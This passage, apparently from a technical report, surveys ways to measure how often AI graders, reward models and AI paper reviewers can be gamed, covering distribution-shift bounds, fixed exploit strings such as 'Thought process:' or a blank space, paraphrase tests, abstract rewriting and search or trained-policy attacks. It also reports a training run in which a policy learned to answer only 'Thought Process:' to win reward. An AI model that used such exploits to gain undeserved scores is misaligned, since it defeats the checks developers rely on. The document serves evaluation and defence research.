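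Dai's objection is weaker for a maths grader with reference answers, because a tester can check the grader's verdicts against them. It applies almost fully to an AI reviewer of research papers, because experts' verdicts would still be opinions even if a panel spent a week on each of fifty papers, as Irving's first suggestion implies.

### When the questions come from a trained model

When reinforcement learning uses a fixed list of problems, the policy controls only its responses, so training cannot change the mix of inputs. Several recent systems give up this protection by training one model to write questions for another. These systems usually rely on labels the models produce themselves rather than an outside answer key, so a wrong label rewards a wrong answer.

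In *VisPlay* (2025), a question-writer learns to ask harder questions about images. As it improved, the estimated accuracy of the labels fell from 72% to 61%. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a fall from 79% to 63% for a similar system called R-Zero. Neither question-writer was trained to produce wrong labels, but VisPlay's reward was highest when the answering model was most uncertain, and its labels are probably least reliable on those questions.

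Label quality does not always decline. In *D²Evo* (2026), the question-writer writes variations on existing problems. Over three rounds, the questions for one model became considerably harder, yet agreement between its labels and those of a stronger model rose from 64.5% to 76.5%. Staying close to existing problems may have kept the questions answerable, although the systems differ in other ways too.

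*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which one model writes questions and answers from source documents, and a second model tries to answer the questions. The rewards depend on whether the two models' answers match. An outside model with access to the sources checked how often the two agreed on a wrong answer. That rate rose over three rounds from 0.4% to 6.1% for a smaller pair of models and from 0.3% to 8.8% for a larger pair.

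The induced distribution may explain only part of this rise, because the second model had also learned from the first one's wrong answers. To separate the two effects, the researchers had the same questions scored by models that had not trained on the relevant documents, and false agreement dropped to 0.4% and 0.1%. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from changes in the scoring model rather than from the choice of questions. Testing the original evaluator on the new inputs is a good way to check for this whenever a share rises during training.

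### How much a shift can raise the share

A developer who has measured the share on one distribution can limit what it will be on another by limiting how far the inputs can move. Let $Q$ be the tested distribution and $P$ the one that the evaluator will face, and suppose that no input is more than $c$ times as frequent under $P$ as under $Q$. If $B$ is the set of gameable inputs, then

$$G_P = \sum_{x \in B} P(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in B} c\,Q(x) = c\,G_Q$$

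The share of gameable inputs can therefore grow at most $c$-fold. If it is 0.1% on natural inputs and $c$ is 200, it can reach 20%, but only if every gameable input becomes 200 times as frequent and the other inputs shrink from 99.9% to 80%. Each ordinary input would become only about a fifth rarer, so somebody watching typical inputs might not notice much change. If $c$ is 1,000 or more, the bound is 100% and no longer limits the share.

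$c$ depends on how much choice the agent has. Suppose a debater receives $k$ questions drawn at random from the natural distribution and may put one of them to the judge. It can choose a particular question only if that question is among the $k$, and the chance of this is at most $k$ times the question's natural frequency. So $c$ is at most $k$. If 0.1% of natural questions are gameable and the debater receives 200, at least one gameable question turns up in 18% of sets. A debater that always recognised and chose a gameable question would put one to the judge 18% of the time, close to the limit of 20%.

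An agent that can write any question it likes has no such limit. If it always asks a question that used to come up one time in a billion, $c$ is a billion. Restricting the agent's choice of questions is therefore a safeguard whose effect developers can calculate, and they can apply it without knowing where the evaluator's weaknesses are.

A different bound suits traffic that stays mostly the same but gains a new component, such as inputs from a newly launched product. If 95% of inputs still come from the tested distribution and 5% are of an unknown kind, a share of 0.1% can rise to about 5.1% at most. This bound holds however strange the new inputs are, because it depends on what proportion of the traffic they make up.

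Nobody can measure $c$ for each free-text input, because most inputs occur only once. Developers can compare how common various topics or lengths are before and after, but this can miss a shift within a category. For example, geometry problems may stay at 10% of inputs while an agent replaces all of them with the few kinds that fool the grader.

### Reweighting and reporting by stratum

When the new mix of inputs is known, a tester can often correct the share without running another test. Suppose a grader's test set contains mostly algebra, while the training run will use equal amounts of algebra and geometry:

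| Topic | Problems tested | Gameable | Share | Proportion of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 900 | 18 | 2% | 50% |
| Geometry | 100 | 30 | 30% | 50% |

The raw share is 48 out of 1,000, or 4.8%. In the training run it will be half of 2% plus half of 30%, which is 16%. The general method, called importance weighting, multiplies each result by how much more frequent the input is in the new distribution:

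$$\hat{G}_P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if input $x_i$ is gameable and 0 otherwise. Each geometry problem here gets a weight of 5 and each algebra problem a weight of about 0.56, which again gives 16%.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses this method to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its results on another. The method works only if every prompt that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. If a tenth of the training prompts are about probability and the test set has none, weighting can't make up for the missing results. If the rest are split evenly between algebra and geometry, the share could be anywhere from 14.4% to 24.4%. The tester then has to find some probability problems or report the whole range.

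Thin coverage causes a milder version of the same trouble. If only 10 of the 1,000 test problems were geometry, each would have a weight of 50, and one more gameable problem among them would raise the estimate by 5 percentage points. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the test set would be about as informative as 40 problems drawn directly from the training prompts. The same paper treats high variance in the weights as a sign that the source and target are poorly matched.

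Reweighting also corrects only the features the tester thought to use. Nubank's simulated conversations could be made to match real ones in length by giving the short ones about four times their original weight, but the customers would still be simulated and could differ from real ones in other ways.

Stratified sampling avoids extreme weights by fixing the number of inputs from each group, or stratum, in advance. The tester might draw 500 algebra and 500 geometry problems, measure a share for each, and combine them in the proportions a given use requires. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest a related approach: sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the oversampling.

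Publishing the share for each stratum lets readers apply their own mix. The worst stratum deserves prominence because no mix can have a higher share than it does. If the grader's shares are 2% for algebra and 30% for geometry, no mix of these problems can exceed 30%. This limit can be much tighter than the shift bound. Moving from 10% geometry to all geometry makes each geometry problem 10 times as frequent, so the shift bound is 10 times the original 4.8%, or 48%. However, the 30% limit assumes that the problems within each stratum stay representative, and an agent that can choose its geometry problems would have no reason to choose representative ones.

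Topic, length and difficulty are sensible strata to begin with. Difficulty has to be measured relative to a particular policy, so Lyu and colleagues had their policy attempt each of 21,845 maths problems eight times. They called a problem hard if the policy solved it once or twice and easy if it solved it five to seven times. Their judges accepted known bad patterns equally often in both groups, at 14.7%, yet policies learned to exploit the judges only on the hard problems. Difficulty is therefore worth reporting even when the acceptance rates are the same. A tester should also include problems that the policy never solved, which both groups leave out, because honest work gets the least reward there.

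Dividing the inputs more finely catches more kinds of shift but leaves fewer inputs in each stratum, so the worst result depends more on chance. Suppose a grader can be gamed on 5% of inputs in every stratum, and a tester examines 20 strata of 50 inputs each. The chance that at least one stratum shows a rate of 12% or more is over one half. Confidence intervals for each stratum help readers account for this, and retesting the apparent worst stratum on fresh inputs shows whether its rate is still high.

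## Testing with fixed and rewritten responses

The easiest way to test for gaming on a sample of inputs is to choose the bad responses in advance and never use the evaluator's scores to improve them. The tester can submit the same string on every input, change a response in a way that should not affect the evaluator's verdict, or have another language model rewrite a response once. These tests are good for comparing evaluators because anyone can run the same responses against a new one. But they can greatly underestimate the share of inputs on which an evaluator can be gamed, because they don't search for the response that works best on each input.

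### Responses with no content

Zhao and colleagues tested 12 graders with ten fixed responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers, four of which are the word "Solution" in different languages. None of these answers a question, so every YES from a grader is an error and the labels don't need checking. Each grader judged all ten responses on 18,252 questions from five test sets, giving more than 180,000 verdicts per grader. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten responses, with the rate for the most successful response in brackets. General-Verifier is a small model trained to compare answers, and Master-RM-7B is a model the researchers trained to resist such responses.

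| Grader | Factual and commonsense | Open-domain reasoning | Grade-school maths | High-school maths | Olympiad-level maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% (28.9%) | 20.2% (40.6%) | 21.5% (53.6%) | 17.5% (42.6%) | 3.6% (15.3%) |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% (4.1%) | 2.6% (11.3%) | 4.7% (15.0%) | 25.6% (57.7%) | 28.2% (56.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% (70.5%) | 62.3% (72.8%) | 87.6% (90.9%) | 78.7% (88.6%) | 54.0% (90.9%) |
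| General-Verifier | 4.6% (26.7%) | 6.1% (28.6%) | 9.4% (53.4%) | 13.8% (66.8%) | 14.7% (87.0%) |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.7% (2.9%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

Which model is easier to fool depends on the question set. GPT-4o's rate is about 15 times Claude 4's on the factual questions, while Claude 4's is nearly eight times GPT-4o's on the olympiad problems. Averaged over all five sets, the rates are close, at 14.6% for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Claude 4. A developer choosing between them needs the column that resembles the planned inputs, not the overall average.

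The exact string matters at least as much. On olympiad problems, General-Verifier accepts "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time, a blank space 50.5% of the time, and each of the other eight strings at most 5.7% of the time. A policy that had learned to output "Thought process:" would be accepted far more often than the ten-string average of 14.7%.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o accepts "Solution" 40.1% of the time, "Solution:" 36.6% of the time and "The solution" 7.6% of the time. To find new strings, Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three of their openers, and randomly picked six of the closest matches. GPT-4o accepted these six on 26.3% of grade-school problems on average, slightly more often than the original ten strings.

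### The same grader with a different prompt

When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the grader's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on grade-school maths fell from 87.6% to 0.0%. On open-domain reasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. They suspect that large models sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own result instead of with the response, which a grader can't do without the question.

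Asking for reasoning before the verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts had no consistent effect. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the factual questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rate on grade-school maths from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B and found it hard to fool. For each of 471 maths problems, they drew one random example from each of 13 types of pattern, including lone symbols, gibberish and injected instructions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of these responses on average and 0.4% of the lone symbols. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, it accepted a blank or a punctuation mark on 70% to 87% of high-school problems. The problems, symbols and prompts all differed between the studies, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Huang and colleagues describe adding the question to the prompt for verifiers trained for the task.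 If general-purpose models such as Qwen2.5-72B did not see the question, that may explain much of the gap. Either way, the model's acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

Two versions of xVerify, small models trained to give a verdict directly, resisted Huang and colleagues' patterns best. None of six representative patterns fooled either model on more than 1.1% of problems, while the highest rate for a verifier that wrote out its reasoning was 77.9%. When the researchers trained a policy against the larger xVerify, the rewards from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts.

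They attribute the difference partly to the grader's lack of reasoning, since a bad response can steer what a verifier writes before its verdict. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt also required a bare YES or NO, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted most of their strings. The difference may come from combining specialised training with a direct verdict. Multi-sub RM, another grader trained to give bare verdicts, accepted the ten strings only 1.1% of the time on average, while General-Verifier, which has specialised training but reasons first, accepted them 9.7% of the time. This is only a plausible guess, because the graders differ in many other ways.

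### A repaired grader

Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B on an existing set of 160,000 graded responses plus 20,000 new ones labelled NO. To make the new ones, they had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions step by step and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just describes what the solver is about to do. The training data contained none of the ten test strings, yet the grader accepted them only 0.1% of the time on average.

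Much of the improvement seems to come from ordinary training. The untrained base model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the strings 12.6% of the time. Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had built from the same base model and the same 160,000 responses, accepted them 1.1% of the time, although it used a different prompt. The extra 20,000 examples lowered the rate from 1.1% to 0.1%, and lowered the highest rate for any string on any test set from 11.5% to 2.9%.

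A grader can also get a low false-positive rate by rejecting nearly everything. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the ten strings less often than any larger model in its family, but its agreement with human verdicts was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). Master-RM-7B had a kappa of 0.90, almost the same as Multi-sub RM's 0.91. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of grading errors, cites a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Reports of how often a grader accepts bad responses should therefore also include how often it rejects good ones.

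The near-zero rates for Master-RM-7B apply to strings that, like its extra training examples, open a response without giving a solution. Zhao and colleagues note that other cues, such as phrases suggesting that the solver has checked the work, may come at the end of a response, and they leave these for future study. If developers train on a published list of strings, a later test with the same list will reflect that training and reveal little about unlisted strings.

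### Changes that should leave the verdict alone

Another low-effort test is to change a response without changing its quality and check whether the verdict stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied it to four widely used maths checkers by rewriting reference answers in ways that provably keep their mathematical meaning. Every rejection is therefore an error, and no person has to confirm it.

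Across 307,420 verdicts on the same rewritten answers, individual checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of these answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's failures on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

Since all of these answers are correct, the test can reveal only wrong rejections. A checker that accepted everything would score 100%. To find wrong acceptances, a tester has to make small changes that turn correct answers into wrong ones, such as altering one digit. Gupta and Joshi report that Xin's audit found one flaw of this kind, in a multi-stage checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A policy that answered 20,001 instead of 20,000 would have received full reward.

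Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reward models in *reWordBench*. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. The transformations should not change which response is better. Some add quotation marks or spaces, some paraphrase the text or introduce typing errors, and others target code, mathematics or safety. The researchers then measured the ranking accuracy of ten of the top models on RewardBench, meaning the percentage of pairs in which the model still scores the better response higher. Accuracy fell substantially across models and transformations, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing.

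One transformation exposed a flaw in the benchmark. In every maths pair, the better response gave its final answer in a box and the worse one gave it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently been rewarding the box as well as the mathematics. This matters for training because a policy can also put wrong answers in a box.

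Most of the other transformations provide less evidence about gaming. Several change the prompt, which a policy usually cannot do, and many change both responses in the same way. The drop in accuracy is also a net figure. Suppose a reward model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly, and a tester then rewords only the worse response in each pair. If 10 correct rankings become wrong and 5 wrong ones become correct, accuracy drops by 5 points. But a policy that could use either wording would beat the better response on 20 pairs, the original 10 plus the 10 new ones. A tester who saves the verdict for each version can count these pairs directly.

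Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat pairs, the transformations reduced a standard model's accuracy from 93.6% to 78.3% and the new model's from 90.5% to 82.6%. The new model also lost less accuracy under transformations it had not trained on. When the researchers used the reward models to choose training responses or outputs for a language model, the results from the new model won up to 59% of comparisons.

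Paraphrasing can also show whether a policy has already learned to exploit an evaluator's preference for certain wording. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased its responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the reward the policy had gained in training. If the rephrased solutions were as sound as the originals, that part of the gain came from the policy's wording rather than better reasoning.

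### Rewriting by another model

Instead of using one fixed string on every input, a tester can have a language model write a different bad response for each, and these responses usually look like normal text. But a rewrite may also improve the work and deserve a higher score, so the tester needs a way to keep the quality constant.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper's text, and left the experiments, analyses and conclusions alone. Their main sample was 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each reviewed the papers and scored them from 1 to 10. The study used three kinds of rewrite: one kept the abstract's meaning, one replaced it with a new abstract written from a summary of the paper, and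 one exaggerated the paper's contribution.

The researchers had each paper reviewed eight times before and eight times after the change. They counted an attack as successful if the average score rose and a one-sided statistical test put the probability of such a rise by chance below 5%. Using the best of the three strategies for each paper, the researchers succeeded on about 38% of papers. In those cases, the score rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. If any rise in the average counted as a success, the rate was over 60%.

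Each paper had three chances to pass a test at the 5% level, one for each strategy, so luck alone could produce successes on up to 15% of papers. The share of papers that rewriting really helps is therefore probably somewhat below 38%. A success also requires only a higher score, not a changed decision. On the reviewers' scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it, so a rise from 3 to 4 counts as a success but would not get a paper accepted. A conference would want to know the share of papers that crossed the threshold, which must be smaller than the share whose scores rose.

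The success rate was more than 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had first clearly rejected and less than 30% for borderline papers. This is worrying if a conference uses AI reviews to screen out weak submissions. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because low scores have more room to rise. A low first score is also partly bad luck, so a second set of reviews would tend to be higher even if the abstract hadn't changed. Averaging eight reviews reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it.

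Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation. Clearer writing might deserve a better presentation score, but a new abstract cannot make an experiment sounder, so most of the increase looks undeserved. More polished writing is unlikely to be the main cause, because the abstracts written from summaries were slightly less fluent than the originals by one automatic measure.

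The 38% comes from a small adaptive search, not a single rewrite. In most settings, the researchers ran five rounds of four rewrites, had the AI reviewer score every version several times, and carried the best one forward. They came closest to testing without feedback when they showed the finished abstracts to a different model, or to the same model with a different prompt. Success rates generally fell, but the successful abstracts gained about as much as before. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) also finds that paraphrased abstracts remain effective with reviewers not used in the search. As a defence, it proposes paraphrasing each submission again before review, which removes some of the advantage.

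The choice of papers matters here too. On 20 published papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, the strongest single strategy succeeded on four (20%) with Gemini 3 Flash and one (5%) with GPT 5.4 Mini. Li and colleagues suggest that the abstract counted for less because it was only about 1.5% of these longer texts. The papers were also of a different quality and the reviewers used different criteria, so length is only one possible reason.

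### Whether the old weaknesses persist in newer judges

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for questions about images and tested it on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds. The judge graded each response on about three criteria. The rates below are the percentages of criteria on which it gave undeserved credit.

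| Kind of bad response | Undeserved credit |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the question | 1.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% |
| Reasoning with no final answer | 11.5% |
| Written to exploit the judge's known weaknesses | 18.0% |

The crudest responses rarely fooled this judge. Responses that never commit to an answer, but may mention the correct one several times, fooled it more often. Responses that the researchers had produced by probing the judge fooled it most often, and a fixed test would not include these.

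Yu and colleagues also tried versions of the judge with fewer safeguards. Normally, the model that extracts an answer from the response can't see the correct answer, so it can't copy it. When the researchers let it see everything, accuracy on ordinary responses fell only from 95.0% to 94.6%, but undeserved credit for responses with no final answer rose from 11.5% to 15.7%. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have had little reason to keep the safeguard.

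Other recent graders still have the old weaknesses. In 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 14 known patterns and found that some accepted lone symbols on many problems. Rewritten abstracts also succeeded against GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that newer general-purpose models are still sensitive to wording. It is less clear how often the strongest current models accept a blank or a colon. Gupta and Joshi's synthesis covers studies up to September 2026, but its rates for such strings come from older models, such as GPT-4o and o1. Size alone is a poor guide to how easily a model is fooled, because within the Qwen2.5 family the middle-sized models were harder to fool than the largest ones.

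A fixed set of responses also becomes outdated as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. A test with a weak model's mistakes, or with blank spaces, would have missed this drop.

### Who would submit these responses

The most useful fixed tests for a homework grader are blank answers, unfinished solutions and wrong answers with convincing working. Students leave answers blank or run out of time after writing "Solution". Few would submit only a colon unless they had heard that it works, although such a tip could spread quickly. The strings in other languages matter only if students write in those languages or learn the trick.

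Rewriting an abstract is much more tempting than submitting a blank paper, which no author would do. Li and colleagues estimate that a rewrite costs about $1 and takes five minutes, and it is hard to tell apart from normal editing. Many authors already ask a language model to improve their abstracts, so some may get better AI reviews this way without meaning to.

A policy in training may submit anything that gets rewarded, however odd. Zhao and colleagues gave 5,000 new questions to the policy from the collapsed run that led to their discovery. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:", and the grader it had trained against marked about 90% of its responses correct. A policy can easily find this exploit by chance, because many ordinary solutions begin with such an opener and the policy only has to stop early.

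A minimum response length would exclude all ten of Zhao and colleagues' strings, but it would not exclude the long stretches of gibberish that the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiments learned to write, or a fluent solution that ends in the wrong answer.

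## Searching for high-scoring bad responses with feedback from the evaluator

A search with feedback submits a response to the evaluator and uses the score to decide what to keep or try next. It usually finds more high-scoring bad responses than a fixed test does, because what fools an evaluator often depends on the evaluator and the input. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *JevAdvBench*, using Jev, a model that judges a text by returning a probability, an option or a level on a scale. The attacker writes part of that text, much as a policy writes the response that a grader sees. On the same 465 pairs of question and attack method, a language model's first proposed edit turned a correct verdict into a wrong one 13.1% of the time. Searches that used Jev's answers to improve the edits succeeded about 29.0% of the time within 24 queries and 43.2% of the time by the end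 of their budgets.

The simplest way to search is to sample many responses and keep the bad ones that score highest. Another is to edit an existing response step by step, using the evaluator's feedback to guide the edits. Training a policy to write bad responses that score highly takes the most compute.

### Why a finite search gives a lower bound

Let $S_n(x)$ be the responses that a search with budget $n$ tries on input $x$. They all belong to $A(x)$, the set of responses that the gaming party may submit, so

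$$G_n = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\text{some } y \in S_n(x) \text{ is bad and passes}\big] \;\le\; G$$

Extending a search adds responses to $S_n(x)$ without removing any, so $G_n$ can only rise or stay the same. Adding a second kind of search has the same effect if the tester counts every input on which either search succeeds.

Li and colleagues tested PAI-Judge, a judging service from Alibaba Cloud, by repeatedly rewriting a flawed response in light of the scores it received. This search alone produced no stable gain. When they combined such rewrites with long, irrelevant endings, the average score ranged from about 3 to about 8 out of 10, although the flaws remained.

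The inequality assumes that every counted success is real. In one attack, Hu and colleagues added wrong answer options that closely resembled the right one. Counting every changed verdict would have given a success rate of 38.4%, but many of the new options restated the right answer, and the rate fell to 8.3% once they removed the invalid edits. A search with careless labels can therefore report a share well above the true share. Random changes in the verdict can also inflate the count, although Jev's answers to unchanged questions were wrong only 0.17% of the time.

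### Sampling many responses and keeping the best

Suppose each try on input $x$ has a chance $q(x)$ of producing a bad response that passes. If the tries are independent, all $n$ fail with probability $(1 - q(x))^n$. Averaging the chance of at least one success over the inputs gives the expected share:

$$G_n = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[1 - (1 - q(x))^n\big]$$

With one try, this is the average chance of an undeserved success. As $n$ grows, it approaches the share of inputs where $q(x)$ is above zero, which is the most this sampling method can find. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the same formula for the chance of sampling a correct answer and also lets a verifier's false-positive rate vary by task.

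The table shows the expected share for three evaluators. For evaluator A, 10% of inputs have a 5% chance per try and the rest have none. For evaluator B, every input has a 0.5% chance per try. Evaluator C is like A, except that another 20% of inputs have a 1 in 100,000 chance per try.

| Tries per input | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
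| 100 | 9.9% | 39.4% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 99.3% | 10.2% |
| 100,000 | 10.0% | 100% | 22.6% |

Testing each input once measures only the average chance of success, however many inputs are tested, so it cannot distinguish these evaluators. With 100 tries per input, B's share is about four times A's, and A's can never exceed 10% however many tries are made. Using the average chance of 0.5% in the formula would give the right answer for B but a large overestimate for A. The tester therefore needs to try each input repeatedly.

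Real evaluators can be much easier to game on some prompts than on others. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained policies to write meaningless text that reward models score highly. One test used eight responses to each of 100 prompts, and 743 of the 800 responses (92.9%) outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. If the chance of success had been the same on every prompt, every prompt would almost certainly have had at least one success. Instead, the attack failed all eight times on six prompts, which account for 48 of the 57 failures, and it nearly always worked on the other 94.

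When an ordinary policy is trying to solve problems, false positives are especially common among its accepted answers to hard problems. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped maths problems by how many attempts a model needed before a verifier accepted one. Human experts judged that 28% of the accepted answers were false positives when two attempts were enough, 35% when the model needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight.

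Arithmetic explains the trend. Suppose a verifier passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. About 5% of the accepted answers are wrong if the model solves a problem half the time, but almost half are wrong if it solves the problem only 5% of the time. A developer who keeps sampling until something passes will collect many bad answers to hard problems, even if nobody is trying to game the verifier.

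### Reading a budget curve

A budget curve plots the share of inputs on which the search succeeds against the number of tries. A tester who saves every verdict can draw the whole curve from one run. If 5 of 100 tries succeeded on some input, a random 10 of them would include at least one success about 42% of the time. Averaging this figure over all inputs gives the expected share at 10 tries. For jailbreaks, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) drew 10,000 samples per request to measure success rates at up to 1,000 tries.

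If the curve is still rising at the end of the budget, a longer search would probably find more gameable inputs. A flat curve is harder to interpret. Evaluator C's share barely changes between 100 and 1,000 tries, yet 30% of its inputs are gameable.

A plateau is good evidence against weaknesses that the search would hit fairly often. If 1,000 independent samples all fail to fool the evaluator on an input, the chance that a single sample succeeds on that input is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But a plateau is not evidence about responses that the sampler never writes. If the sampler always writes a full solution, its curve will stay flat even if the evaluator would pass a response containing only a blank space on every problem.

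Two checks make a plateau more convincing. The first is to run the same search on an evaluator with a known weakness, such as the fine-tuned verifier that accepts a lone "{" on 63% of maths problems. If the search succeeds on far fewer problems than that, its plateau on a new grader means little. The second is to try a different kind of search on the inputs where the original search failed.

The formula does not apply to searches that learn from earlier scores, because their tries are not independent, so the tester has to measure those curves directly. A sensible budget depends on the method. Among successful attacks on Jev, those that added arguments or commands needed a median of 24 queries, while synonym swaps needed 109 and character edits 578. A budget of 100 queries would have missed most of the successful character edits. Their full budget was 1,024 queries, and since many successes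 came late, a longer search would probably have found more.

### Guided editing

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges with eight kinds of stylistic edit, such as changes in length or tone. The search made 25 edits for each question, kept a pool of the highest-scoring versions, and learned from the scores which edit to try next. It raised the judge's score in more than 65% of cases, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale.

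The original answers were good and any increase in score counted as a success, so this result is not a gameable share. Some of the increase may also be luck, because the search kept the best of 25 scores. The method is still useful for measuring how much a judge rewards style.

Learning which edits to try helped less than trying many and keeping the best. On a benchmark of AI reviews of machine-learning papers, the average score from the model DeepSeek-R1 was initially 5.67. Choosing edits at random but keeping the best versions raised it to 7.31, and learning which edits to choose raised it to 7.63. Random choice achieved more than 80% of the gain, which suggests that a tester with little time can get most of the benefit from a simple search.

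The edits that worked were often specific to one judge. For example, two judges gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while two others gave them lower scores. Answers that had fooled one judge often failed with another, so reusing them on a new judge will usually find fewer high-scoring bad answers than a fresh search.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran a much larger search against reward models. They took 100 prompts, each with one good response and three worse ones, and edited the worse responses to try to make them outscore the good one. Each search ran for up to 512 steps and scored up to 256 candidates per step. They used only prompts that all their models had ranked correctly before any editing, so the success rates exclude ordinary mistakes.

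They attacked a standard reward model and one they had trained to resist several kinds of attack. The average number of steps, in brackets, counts each failed search as 512.

| Kind of edit | Standard model | Model trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random character and word changes | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Word-fragment swaps chosen using the model's gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
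| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

Resistance improved least against plausible word swaps, which were not in the training examples. These swaps still succeeded on nearly every response but took more steps. With a smaller search, a slower attack can look like a failed one. Tamber and colleagues saw this in a test on a document-retrieval model, where training against attacks appeared to help much more when they used a smaller search.

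The gradient-guided search needs access to the reward model's weights and took about 24 hours per model on one high-end GPU. The plausible swaps need only the evaluator's scores, so an outsider who can query it often enough could use them.

### Training a policy to find bad responses

Editing has to start again on every input, whereas a trained policy can learn a weakness on some inputs and exploit it on others. Bukharin and colleagues trained such a policy with two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$. If a response scored above the target's average for ordinary responses to that prompt, the policy received

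$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

with $\lambda$ greater than 1. Responses below the threshold always earned less. The policy therefore had to find text that the target scored well and the second model scored badly. The second model acted as a cheap substitute for a gold label during the search, and people or stronger AI judges checked the results afterwards.

The researchers attacked three reward models among the best on the benchmark RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model preferred the attacking response and people preferred the alternative. People judged 50 comparisons for each method. The middle column gives results for an ordinary policy that the researchers trained three times as long as was best for its performance.

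| Reward model | Synonym swaps | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Policy trained to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron 340B | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

Each target had a different weakness. Skywork rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B gave high scores to text without punctuation. A list of fixed tests might include one of these weaknesses but probably not all of them.

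The ordinary policy succeeded much less often, so a high success rate for the attacking policy does not mean that normal training will find the same flaws. Bukharin and colleagues note that over-trained policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

The attack's measured success rate also depended on who labelled the responses. For Llama-Nemotron, it was 83.0% with human labels but only 24% with labels from the AI judge Llama 405B. The researchers suggest that the attacking responses may have fooled the AI judges too. If so, AI labels alone would underestimate the success rate.

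Small changes to the objective mattered even more. In tests with a synthetic gold label, the full method succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts by the strict criterion. Giving the two reward models equal weight reduced this to 16.4%, and removing the score threshold reduced it to zero. Someone who had tried only the version without the threshold might have concluded that the reward model was robust.

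The researchers paired about 1,000 attacking responses with better ordinary ones, added these pairs to the original data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then trained another policy to attack it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. In the experiments with real preference data, policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. The new reward model's accuracy on RewardBench also rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

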